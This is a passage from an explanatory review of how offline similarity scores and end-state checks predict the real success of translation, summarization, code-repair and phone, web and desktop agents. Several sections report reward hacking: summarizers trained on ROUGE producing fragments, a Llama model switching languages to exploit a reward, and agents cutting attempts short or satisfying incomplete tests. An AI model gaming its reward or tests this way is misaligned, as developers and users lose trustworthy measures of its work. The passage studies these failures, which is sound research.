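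*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends testing planners both on real recordings and in a closed-loop simulator where other traffic reacts. Neither test establishes how a planner will perform on real roads, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that theirs does. Aich and colleagues tested small physical vehicles. On longer outdoor routes with a remote-controlled car, their uncertainty-weighted measure was the best predictor of completed routes, but plain error in steering and speed control predicted the driving score better.

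## Training models to raise a similarity score

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers applied the similarity score to a finished system, but developers can also use it in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A similarity score is a convenient reward because a computer can calculate it millions of times without running the model's output.

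A similarity score that tracks outcomes may stop doing so once a model is trained to raise it. Before such training, overlap with the reference and quality usually rise together because both depend on how well the system handles the task. Training on the score rewards overlap however the model achieves it, including in ways that were rare before training.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's summaries is a jumble of key words that gets a higher ROUGE score than any real summary. An evaluator who checks 100 summaries will probably see no jumbles and conclude that ROUGE works well. But if a program draws N summaries and keeps the one with the highest ROUGE score, it keeps a jumble with probability 1 − 0.999^N, which is 0.4% for 4 summaries, 6% for 64 and 87% for 2,048. Reinforcement learning can also make the model produce jumbles more often, because each rewarded jumble makes the next one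 more likely.

A score's random errors tend to average out over thousands of training tasks, so they do less harm than errors a model can repeat. Even a score weakly related to quality can therefore improve a model, as long as the model finds no repeatable error. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that, in many cases, selecting outputs by an imperfect score must eventually make them worse. The experiments had mixed results.

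### Google's translator

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network that first learned to predict human translations word by word. Google then refined it by reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the reward was a close relative called GLEU:

GLEU = the smaller of precision and recall, counting all runs of one to four words together

For the earlier reference "the flight leaves at nine tomorrow morning", the correct translation "the plane departs at nine tomorrow morning" matches 11 of 22 runs of one to four words and scores 0.50. The wrong translation "the flight leaves at nine tomorrow evening" matches 18 and scores 0.82. Refinement also included some of the network's original training on human translations, which made the process more stable.

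Google tested the refinement on English-to-French translation, combining eight networks in each neural system. Human raters scored 500 sentences from 0 to 6.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before refinement | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after refinement | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | not given | 4.82 |

Replacing the phrase-based system with the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, the 0.81-point BLEU gain from refinement with reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but the rating did not rise. The paper suggests three possible reasons: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and quality. The results do not show which of these applies. Mathur and colleagues later found that raters often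 saw no difference between systems up to three BLEU points apart, so the flat rating does not prove that the network had learned to exploit BLEU. Google was doubtful enough about the refinement to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

### A summarizer trained only on ROUGE

A year later, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) found clear harm from this kind of training. For each news article, the network wrote one summary by always taking the most probable next word and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Training made the random summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score, and less likely otherwise. Another version of the network combined this reward with ordinary training to predict the reference's words.

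Five people rated each summary of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The raters gave the version with the highest ROUGE scores the lowest ratings on both criteria. Its summaries often trailed off into fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and had a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, higher than the other two versions scored on the same article. Because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, even a fragment can add to the score. Training a model to predict the reference's words discourages such fragments because they are improbable as text. When the researchers tried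 ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

The mixed version beat ordinary training on all four measures, so a ROUGE reward can help when something else keeps the text readable. Readable summaries can still be false. The mixed version's summary of the same race wrongly described the driver Jenson Button as a rival's team mate. The paper's abstract can also mislead, because it attributes both the 41.16 score and the better human ratings to "our model", when they came from two different versions.

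### Choosing the best of 2,048 summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of selecting summaries for high ROUGE scores, without training a model on ROUGE. A language model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, and a program kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or one of several reward models, which are networks trained on human choices between pairs of summaries. People then compared that summary with the one the post's author had written. As the number of candidates grew, human preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than for those chosen by the reward models.

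They also found that ROUGE became less informative as summaries improved. When two summaries came from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, ROUGE picked the one people preferred about 57% of the time. For a model trained on human preferences, it did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. This drop can't be due to the model exploiting ROUGE, because it wasn't trained to raise ROUGE. These pairs were also harder to judge. Human judges agreed with one another on about 60% of them, compared with about 70% of the pairs from the imitation model. The largest reward model still picked the preferred summary in 62% of the harder pairs.

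Reward models have limits too. When the researchers trained summarizers against an early one, light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually a higher predicted preference went with a lower real one. To limit this, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the summary under the trained model ÷ its probability under the starting model)

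A larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. With a suitable β, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large.

### Patches rewarded for resembling the real one

More recent work has had better results with similarity rewards. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on bug fixes from GitHub, where running every project's tests would have been impractical. The model received an issue and the complete files involved, reasoned about the problem and wrote a patch. A program then compared the patch with the one the project had merged:

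Reward = −1 if the patch has the wrong format; otherwise 2M ÷ T

M is the number of characters in matching blocks, and T is the total number in both patches. This measure has the same fault as edit similarity. In the earlier example of adding two numbers, the line that subtracts scores 0.92, higher than the 0.67 for the correct line with "sum".

The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm, called GRPO, turned each reward into an advantage:

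Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Only differences in score between attempts at the same problem therefore affect training. The score does harm when it ranks those attempts wrongly, but not when it is too high or too low by the same amount for all of them.

Wei and colleagues measured success by running SWE-bench Verified's tests, which were not used to compute the reward. They also excluded that benchmark's projects from training. For the results in the table, each model received the files that needed changing and had to write the repair.

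| Model | Correct format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, one attempt | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, vote over 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Trained on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the reward-trained model's gain over the original model came from formatting. Among correctly formatted answers, 37% of those from the voting version of the original model solved the task, compared with 36% of those from the reward-trained model, although the original model may have managed the format mainly on easier tasks. The model trained on worked examples is a more informative comparison, because it and the reward-trained model both used the format almost perfectly. Of these two, the reward-trained model solved 26 more of the 500 tasks.

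A further experiment suggests that training on the similarity score taught the model more than how to format a patch. The researchers trained another version with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the merged patch and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. This version formatted patches about as well as the one trained on similarity, but it repaired fewer bugs. It almost never produced an exact copy, so it had little to learn from, whereas the similarity reward gave imperfect patches higher scores the closer they were to the merged patch.

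The system achieved the paper's headline result, solving 41.0% of tasks, by generating 500 patches per task and choosing among them with the help of tests that the model had written. With 20 patches per task, it solved 33.6%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage working solutions that differ from the merged one.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to train models on general requests, many of them writing tasks with no single right answer. They first checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to the response that users of a chatbot comparison site had preferred. With five references written by strong language models, it did so 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for a large reward model and 65.1% for choosing the longer response.

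For training, the researchers took 50,000 requests with reference answers, about half written by people and half by models, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and they trained it with GRPO, using each answer's BLEU against the reference as the reward. They compared this with three alternatives on the same requests: imitating the references directly, using a reward model, and giving random rewards. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

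| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

The random-reward runs show that reinforcement learning does not produce these gains with just any reward. BLEU came close to the reward model on the larger Qwen model and did slightly better than the reward model on Llama. Llama had already learned from the full set of references before this comparison. Imitation was the best method on Llama, so the advantage of using BLEU as a reward depends on the model.

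The benchmark scores don't depend on BLEU, but a model still assigns them. Two of the paper's authors therefore compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which training had produced them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model version's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, and the two raters agreed only modestly. The evidence suggests that training on BLEU works about as well as training with one reward model, but it doesn't show whether either model's answers helped users.

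### What separates the successes from the failures

The failures came from older and weaker models. Paulus and colleagues' network learned to write from 287,000 news articles, while Llama and Qwen had learned from vast amounts of text before being rewarded for overlap. If a model rarely writes fragments, training has few to reinforce. *MO-GRPO* (2025) offers more direct evidence that the starting model matters. With the same two rewards for translation into Chinese, ordinary GRPO improved a Qwen model, but a Llama model learned to exploit one reward by answering in other languages. Its share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

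The quality of the references also matters. In Chang and colleagues' preference test, BLEU matched users' preferences more than 72% of the time when a strong model wrote the single reference, but only 60.9% of the time when a very small model did, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look very different. The match rate with a given model's references had a correlation of only 0.34 with the score of the model trained on those references.

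Training for too long remains a risk even with better models and references. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward measured only recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as its reward rose. A reward that balanced recall with precision worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. Chang and colleagues trained on each of their 5,000 requests only once, so their result provides little evidence about the effects of more training.

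Whether an experiment looks like a success also depends on what the researchers measure at the end. Paulus and colleagues' least readable summarizer would have ranked as their best if they had measured only ROUGE. The same problem arises with newer rewards. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) trains a translation model to raise its COMET score and its ratings from language models, then evaluates it mainly with COMET and language models. The model has a lower BLEU score than models trained on reference translations. The paper reasonably attributes this to differences in wording, but the model's COMET gain is weak evidence of better translation, as it was for the WMT systems tuned to COMET.

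### Similarity against other rewards for code

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair code. The reward was either the textual similarity between the model's patch and a human-written one, or a language model's estimate of how similar the two were in meaning. Both rewards helped, but the language model's estimate helped more. Textual similarity worked better when Nvidia treated scores below 0.5 as zero, because score differences between patches that barely resembled the human one were an unreliable guide.

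*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tested several rewards on diffusion models, which refine a whole text in stages instead of writing it from left to right. Rewarding similarity to the reference brought moderate gains, but smaller ones than rewarding static checks, which look for errors in the code without running it. Rewarding passed tests was not consistently the best choice either.

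Partial credit helped in SWE-RL but is not always useful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, rewarded models for the share of tests passed and found no reliable improvement over rewarding only programs that passed every test. Passing more tests did not necessarily bring a program closer to being correct. In SWE-RL, partial credit was compared with a much weaker all-or-nothing reward, which required an exact copy of one person's patch.

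*SWE-TRACE* (2026) warns that a model trained on test results may also learn shortcuts that satisfy an incomplete test suite without solving the issue. A learned substitute for tests must be accurate enough that the agent does not learn to exploit its errors. In *SWE-World* (2026), a network predicted whether a patch would pass the tests. When its accuracy was 58%, the agent's attempts became abnormally short during training, which the researchers interpret as the agent exploiting the reward. Having the network reason before giving its verdict raised its accuracy to 71%. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that training with a well-calibrated reward model raised an agent's success rate by three percentage points over test-based feedback.

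The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends that the main reward for program repair come from running the code whenever tests exist. For security flaws, which often lack a test that shows whether a fix works, it recommends rewarding similarity to a known fix.

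## Why the scores disagree, and when an offline score predicts an agent's success

The similarity scores in the cases above were wrong in different ways. The last column of the table shows whether each score misjudged the level of success, the ranking of systems or individual outputs.

| Case | What the score compared | Outcome | How the score erred | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | Text, with a known solution | Passing tests | Too high | Level |
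| Writing functions | Text, with a known solution | Passing tests | Both ways | Single outputs, ranking of similar models |
| Repository patches | Behaviour, with tests made for one human patch | A maintainer's approval | Mostly too high | Level, perhaps some rankings |
| Translation, rated by people | Text, with a human translation | Raters' scores | Too low for unusual systems, too high for systems tuned to the score | Some rankings, small differences |
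| Translation, used by a program | Text, with a human translation or the source | Whether the program still works | Both ways | Single outputs |
| News summaries, readers' choice | Words, with a published summary | Readers' votes | Too low for GPT-3 | Ranking |
| News summaries, accuracy | Words, with a published summary | Factual errors | Too high for small errors | Single outputs |
| Web agents | Actions, with a recording | Tasks completed on live websites | Too low if every step must match | Level and ranking |
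| Phone agents | Actions, with a recording | Tasks completed in live apps | Too low | Level |
| Driving planners | Positions, with a human's path | Safe progress in a simulator | Both ways | Ranking |

Offline scores gave the wrong level of success in nearly every case. They often still ranked systems correctly, especially when the systems worked alike and differed widely in quality. They were mostly weak predictors of whether a single output would succeed.

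If a score only records whether an output matches, its error has two parts:

Success rate = match rate + share that succeed without matching − share that match but fail

The offline score matches the live success rate only if the two shares cancel out. They did not on the recorded Mind2Web tasks, and the remaining error differed between agents. SeeAct's live success rate was about 34 percentage points above its strict match rate, while FLAN-T5-XL's was about 4 points above. This difference was large enough to reverse the two agents' ranking.

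### Causes that affect any kind of output

When a task has many valid outputs and the evaluator has one reference, most good outputs get too little credit. The problem grows with the freedom the task allows, so it is worse for summaries than for translated code. It also skews rankings toward systems trained on similar references, such as BRIO on news summaries and FLAN-T5-XL on web tasks. Extra references reduce the problem but rarely cover every valid output.

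Small differences with large effects cause the opposite error. A score measures how much of an output differs from the reference, but it doesn't measure the effect of the difference. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains agents to operate desktop computers, describes agents that change a setting correctly but don't click "Save". The task fails, although in a comparison with a recording the missing click would count as only one missed step. Such errors matter more as systems improve, because most of the errors that remain are small.

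References can also be faulty. *GUI-Libra* reports that roughly 20% of steps in AndroidControl, a widely used collection of phone recordings, have errors in the action type or screen position. Its researchers had a model compare 500 of these steps with their written instructions, and kept 398. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, an agent that always acted correctly would match only about 80% of steps. Yet Qu and colleagues found that the agent UI-TARS-72B matched 95% of AndroidControl's steps when it received an instruction for each one. Either the true error rate is lower, the matching rule is lenient, or the agent learned some of the errors in training.

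Optimization makes the other causes worse, because training a system on a score, or selecting outputs by it, favours outputs that match but fail.

### What is different about agents

One cause of disagreement is specific to agents. An agent's actions change the situations it faces next, but a test on recordings leaves out the consequences of its mistakes. This is why web agents that stop too early and driving planners that drift off the road can both score well. A translation system also builds each sentence on its own earlier words, but BLEU scores the text the system actually produced, including any errors that follow from earlier ones.

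Small changes can also lead to different outcomes. Wang and colleagues ran one of their agents 16 times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks in a working computer environment. They turned off random sampling in the model, and the starting states were almost identical, apart from details such as the system date. The agent completed 20.1% of tasks in a single run and 38.6% at least once across the 16 runs. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least 18% of the tasks.

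Part of this variation comes from the choice of route. When asked to reopen the last closed browser tab, the agent sometimes pressed a keyboard shortcut, which takes one step, and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many. Both routes are valid, but the longer one gives the agent more chances to fail. A recording of either route would be little help in predicting how the agent does on the other.

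### A lower bound on an agent's success

*GUI-Libra* contains a theorem that connects the step match rate with the chance of completing a task:

Success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − e)

- H is the maximum number of steps in an attempt.
- C measures how far the agent's situations differ from the recorded ones. For each situation and each step, divide the chance that the agent is in that situation by the situation's share of the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.
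- M is the step match rate, which here means the average chance that the agent chooses the recorded action in a recorded situation.
- e is the average chance that, in a recorded situation, the agent chooses a valid action that the recording does not contain.

Every action is either the recorded one, a valid alternative or invalid, so the chance of an invalid action in a recorded situation is 1 − M − e. Each situation is at most C times as common in the agent's own attempts as in the recordings, so the chance of an invalid action at any one step is at most C × (1 − M − e). The chance of at least one invalid action in an attempt is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Since an attempt has at most H steps, that sum is at most H × C × (1 − M − e). If failure requires an invalid action, the chance of failure has the same upper limit.

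The table shows what the theorem guarantees for three invented agents when C = 1.

| M | e | Invalid actions | Guaranteed success, H = 10 | Guaranteed success, H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 0% | None |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 2% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 1% | 90% | 50% |

The first two agents have the same step match rate but very different guarantees. The third matches far fewer steps but has the best guarantee. Someone who sees only M cannot tell which agent has the best guarantee, because a recording does not show which of the mismatched actions were valid.

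Differences in e can reverse a ranking even when the task is a single decision. In the paper's example above, the agent that matches twice as often succeeds less often because it chooses a valid alternative only 10% of the time, compared with 70% for the other agent.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds only under several conditions, and real tests often break them:

- **Every failed attempt contains an invalid action.** An agent that takes valid but slow steps until it reaches the step limit breaks this condition, unless "valid" excludes such steps.
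- **Every recorded action is valid.** Errors like those reported in AndroidControl break this condition.
- **The agent never meets a situation that the recordings lack.** On a live website, a new date or advertisement is enough to create one, and C then has no finite value.

Even when these conditions hold, C is hard to keep low. The paper counts the agent's history as part of each situation, so an opening situation can occur only at the first step. If recorded tasks average ten steps, opening situations make up a tenth of the recordings, but the agent always starts in one. C is then at least 10, and the 80% guarantee in the table no longer holds. The same proof also works if C compares how often situations occur over a whole attempt instead of at each step. With that definition, C can equal 1 and the 80% guarantee still holds.

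The result is also only a lower bound, and it is often too low to be informative. GUI-Libra-8B, the largest model trained for the paper, matched 64.3% of recorded phone steps and completed 42.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, the test in working phone apps, with a limit of 20 steps per task. With C = 1 and e = 0, the guaranteed success rate would be below −600%. It would reach the actual 42.6% only if about 92% of the agent's mismatched actions were valid.

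An agent can still succeed when the bound is negative, because adding up the chances of error at each step can overstate the overall chance of error, and the theorem doesn't account for recovery from mistakes. If an agent made invalid choices independently at 10% of steps, it would avoid them in about 35% of ten-step attempts, although the theorem's lower bound is zero. The theorem is more useful for identifying the quantities that affect success than for calculating a success rate.

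It also explains why some offline tests are easier to trust. If a task has one step and one valid action, then H = 1 and e = 0, and only C can make the match rate differ from success. Finding a named button on a screen is close to this case. When the researchers trained two models on that task, the models' scores on two separate tests rose together, with a correlation of about 0.98 in the runs without a limit on drift. Both tests were offline, so the correlation does not show how often an agent with the same skill completes a longer task.

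### Limiting drift during training

The theorem suggests that a step match rate should stay more informative if training does not move an agent far from its starting point. *GUI-Libra* tests this with the kind of penalty on drift that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. The paper proves that, if the drift stays below a limit ε in every situation, then:

C ≤ C₀ + H × √(2ε) ÷ ρ

e ≤ δ + √(ε ÷ 2)

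C₀ is C for the starting model, ρ is the share of the rarest recorded situation, and δ is the average chance that the starting model does not choose the recorded action. The second formula limits how many valid alternatives the agent uses. This limit makes M easier to interpret but does not by itself improve the agent.

With realistic numbers, both limits are too loose to be useful. The researchers trained on 40,000 recorded steps. If each step is a different situation, ρ is 1/40,000, and with H = 10 and ε = 0.01 the first formula allows C to grow by more than 56,000. Their smaller starting model matched 44.5% of recorded phone steps, so δ is about 0.55, and the second formula allows more than half of all actions to be valid alternatives. The evidence for the penalty therefore has to come from experiments.

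The researchers trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, with and without the penalty, and rewarded them mainly for matching recorded actions. The reward rose by similar amounts in both conditions, but without the penalty, performance on separate recordings and in AndroidWorld got worse while the reward was still rising. At intermediate points in training, performance on the separate recordings correlated more strongly with performance in AndroidWorld when the penalty was used (Pearson's r = 0.89, Spearman's ρ = 0.83) than when it was not (r = 0.63, ρ = 0.53).

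These results fit the theory, but the difference between the correlations is uncertain. The reported significance levels imply about 14 points in each group. Even if the points were independent, the difference between 0.89 and 0.63 would have a p-value of about 0.11. Many of the points come from successive stages of the same training run, so they are not independent.

The finished 3-billion-parameter models give a further check. The web steps in the table come from Mind2Web and the phone steps from AndroidControl. The researchers had revised both datasets.

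| Version of the model | Web steps matched | Phone steps matched | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 42.7% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| No penalty | 43.8% | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Penalty 50 times larger | 41.4% | 49.8% | 20.0% |
| Small penalty, no written reasoning when tested | 42.5% | 52.0% | 18.3% |
| Small penalty, no written reasoning in training or testing | 43.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% |

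The agent completed 29 of 115 AndroidWorld tasks with the small penalty and 25 with no penalty, a difference that chance could easily explain. Removing written reasoning altogether had a much larger effect. The version without reasoning completed half as many live tasks as the best version, yet it ranked second of the five on the web recordings. On the phone recordings it ranked last, as it did on the live tasks. Recordings from the same kind of device predicted live results better, but the phone test had only 398 recorded steps, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

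### Agreement across different agents

Developers more often need to compare agents from different sources. *GUI-Libra* reports an offline step match rate on phone tasks and an AndroidWorld result for 17 systems. Pearson's r between the two is 0.84, or 0.77 without the weakest system. This is good evidence that offline matching can separate strong phone agents from weak ones.

The two scores agree less well in its web results. Across 13 systems, the share of recorded Mind2Web steps that a system matched correlates with its success on live websites, as assessed by two model judges, at r = 0.73. Without the weakest system, r falls to 0.43. One very poor system had inflated the correlation, as also happens in machine translation.

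Here too, training on recordings seems to favour an agent in offline scoring. GUI-Libra-3B matched 57.3% of phone steps, while GPT-5-mini, working with a separate model that located buttons, matched 52.8%. But in AndroidWorld, GUI-Libra-3B completed 25.2% of tasks and GPT-5-mini 40.9%.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by accepting more than one action per step. Wang and colleagues did this in AgentNetBench, an offline test of 100 tasks recorded on Windows and macOS. In the theorem's terms, this moves some valid alternatives from e into M. The table compares the offline results with success on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, for the five agents that have results on both.

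| Agent | Offline steps accepted | Live tasks completed within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 34.8% |

The two measures put nine of the ten pairs of agents in the same order (Spearman's ρ = 0.90). This agreement is more impressive because OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, while the recordings come from other operating systems. But eight of the ten pairs are easy to order or involve the top agent, and much of the correlation comes from the large gap between the Qwen models and the others.

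The offline test ranked OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues say their own models scored higher because they were trained on recordings from the same collection as the test, in the same action format. OpenAI CUA was also much better at recognizing when to stop, choosing correctly at 80.0% of final steps compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B. As with the web agents that stopped too early, the decision to stop barely affects the offline average but can determine whether a live attempt succeeds.

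The levels are far apart too. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose an accepted action at two-thirds of the recorded steps and completed one live task in twenty.

### Keeping the agent's own history

In semi-online evaluation, the agent keeps its own history where it matches the recording, which removes part of the mismatch that C measures. Qu and colleagues varied how much of the history came from the agent. GUI-Owl-7B, a model built for operating apps, matched more actions when more of the history was its own, especially when this included the most recent steps.

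A higher match rate does not necessarily predict success better. Qu and colleagues tested this by comparing both kinds of score with AndroidWorld results for six models.

| Model | Ordinary offline match rate | Semi-online match rate | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
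| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

They report an R² of 0.48 for ordinary matching and 0.62 for the semi-online version. R² is the square of Pearson's r, and gives the share of the variation in AndroidWorld results that a straight line through the match rates accounts for. The semi-online score looks better, but six models are too few to establish this:

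- An R² of 0.62 corresponds to an r of 0.79. With six models, the 95% interval for r runs from about −0.06 to 0.98.
- Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, R² is 0.67 for ordinary matching and 0.65 for the semi-online version, so the advantage disappears.
- The paper gives two semi-online scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.66% in this comparison and 54.84% in its main results. With the lower figure, the semi-online R² is 0.54, and both methods rank the six models identically.

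The AndroidWorld results are also uncertain, because they depend on how researchers run the model. *GUI-Libra* reports 30.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, or 39.1% with a summary added after each step, compared with 47.6% here. No offline score can agree closely with live results that vary this much between set-ups.

The ordinary match rate misranks one pair of models, and the error is large and unlikely to be noise. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before acting, had the lowest match rate of the six models but completed four times as many live tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Qu and colleagues found that such reasoning often lowered a model's match rate because its choices varied more between attempts, although the recorded action was more likely to appear at least once in eight attempts. This finding and the effect of removing reasoning from GUI-Libra suggest that step matching undervalues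 reasoning. Qu and colleagues describe their method as an approximation that does not replace full online evaluation.

### When to use an offline score

A low step match rate is not enough to reject an agent, because the theorem sets no upper limit on success and the mismatched actions may be valid. A reviewer can estimate e by checking a sample of those actions. Suppose an agent matches 70% of steps. If only 20 of 100 sampled mismatches are valid, the agent acts wrongly at 24% of steps. With independent errors and no recovery, it would complete about 6% of ten-step tasks, which is a good reason to reject it. If 90 of the 100 are valid, it acts wrongly at only 3% of steps and would complete about 74% of those tasks. An evaluator can also reject an agent whose outputs rarely have a usable format, since it cannot act without one.

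Ranking agents by offline score is reasonable when the recordings come from the same kind of device and task as the intended use, and the agents are similar in how they use reasoning and how much they have been exposed to the recordings. The difference between their scores should also be larger than the sampling error, which is about five points either way for a match rate of 60% on 400 steps. Before relying on the ranking, developers should compare it with live results for several agents of the same kind and check that the two still agree when the weakest agent is left out. They need to repeat this check after training an agent to raise its offline score. These conditions are easiest to meet for successive versions of one agent.

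A step match rate should not be the basis for releasing an agent for multi-step tasks. Even with C = 1, guaranteeing 90% success on ten-step tasks requires invalid actions at no more than 1% of steps. To show this with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300 randomly chosen steps and find no invalid action. This check would still not cover situations missing from the recordings, such as an error message that appears only after the agent's own mistake. Approval therefore requires tests in which the agent acts and has to deal with the results. The main exception is a single-step task for which the evaluator can recognize every valid answer and the test cases resemble those in use.

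## Programs that check the result of an agent's work

In the SeeAct study, a person judged whether the agent succeeded in each live run. This is practical for 90 tasks, but not for the thousands of runs developers need to train and compare agents. Many benchmarks instead use an end-state check, in which a program checks whether the agent succeeded.

### Checking a refund

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to take back a lamp. Order 1042 contains the lamp, which cost $40, and a mug. The evaluation has three steps:

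1. A program resets the shop's database to a fixed starting state.
2. The agent talks to the customer, usually played by a language model, and calls functions that read or change the database.
3. When the conversation ends, the program compares the database with a goal state. In the goal state the lamp has the status "refunded", the customer's card has a $40 credit, and every other record is the same as at the start.

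The table shows three invented runs.

| Run | The agent's calls | Final records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find the customer by email, open order 1042, refund the lamp | Lamp refunded | Pass |
| B | Open order 1042, read the returns policy, refund the lamp | Lamp refunded | Pass |
| C | Find the customer by email, open order 1042, refund the lamp, cancel the mug | Lamp refunded, mug cancelled | Fail |

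If Run A were the recorded reference, comparing calls would wrongly favour Run C over Run B. Run C makes all three recorded calls in the right order, and its harmful fourth call comes after the recording ends. Run B differs from the recording at two of the three steps.

The goal state is still a reference, because a person decided in advance what the records should contain, but it specifies only the result and not how the agent reaches it. Like other references, it can reject an acceptable result that nobody anticipated. If the shop also allows refunds as store credit and the customer is happy with that, an agent that gives store credit fails unless the goal state allows for it. The check also misses mistakes that don't appear in the records. For example, an agent passes if it issues the refund but wrongly promises that the money will arrive tomorrow.

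### How four benchmarks check success

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites. When a task is a question, a program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, the program requires an exact match, looks for certain words in the answer, or uses GPT-4 to check whether the two answers mean the same.

When a task requires a change, the program finds the relevant page or record and looks for required content. For example, one task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The program opens the latest post and checks that it is in the forum "nyc" and contains the words "a car in NYC". It checks nothing else, so an agent that also deleted an older post would pass.

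τ-bench tests customer service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. As systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* explains, it compares the environment at the end of the conversation with a target state, as in the refund example. An unwanted change to the database therefore fails the task.

In AppWorld, agents write programs that operate simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. *ProST* (2025) describes a database of 101 tables and 370,000 rows, and 750 tasks, each with its own handwritten conditions, all of which the final database must meet. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), these conditions check for unintended changes as well as task completion. Separate conditions can be more flexible than one complete goal state because they can accept several correct results and still forbid changes elsewhere.

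*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) gives each of its 116 phone tasks its own set-up, success check and clean-up. The check reads the phone's files, app databases and settings, and uses the screen where these are impractical to inspect. For apps that store data in a database, it can look for new and deleted rows, and so detect some side effects within that app. A check that only tests whether a text message exists would miss a second message sent to the wrong person.

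### Credit for doing nothing

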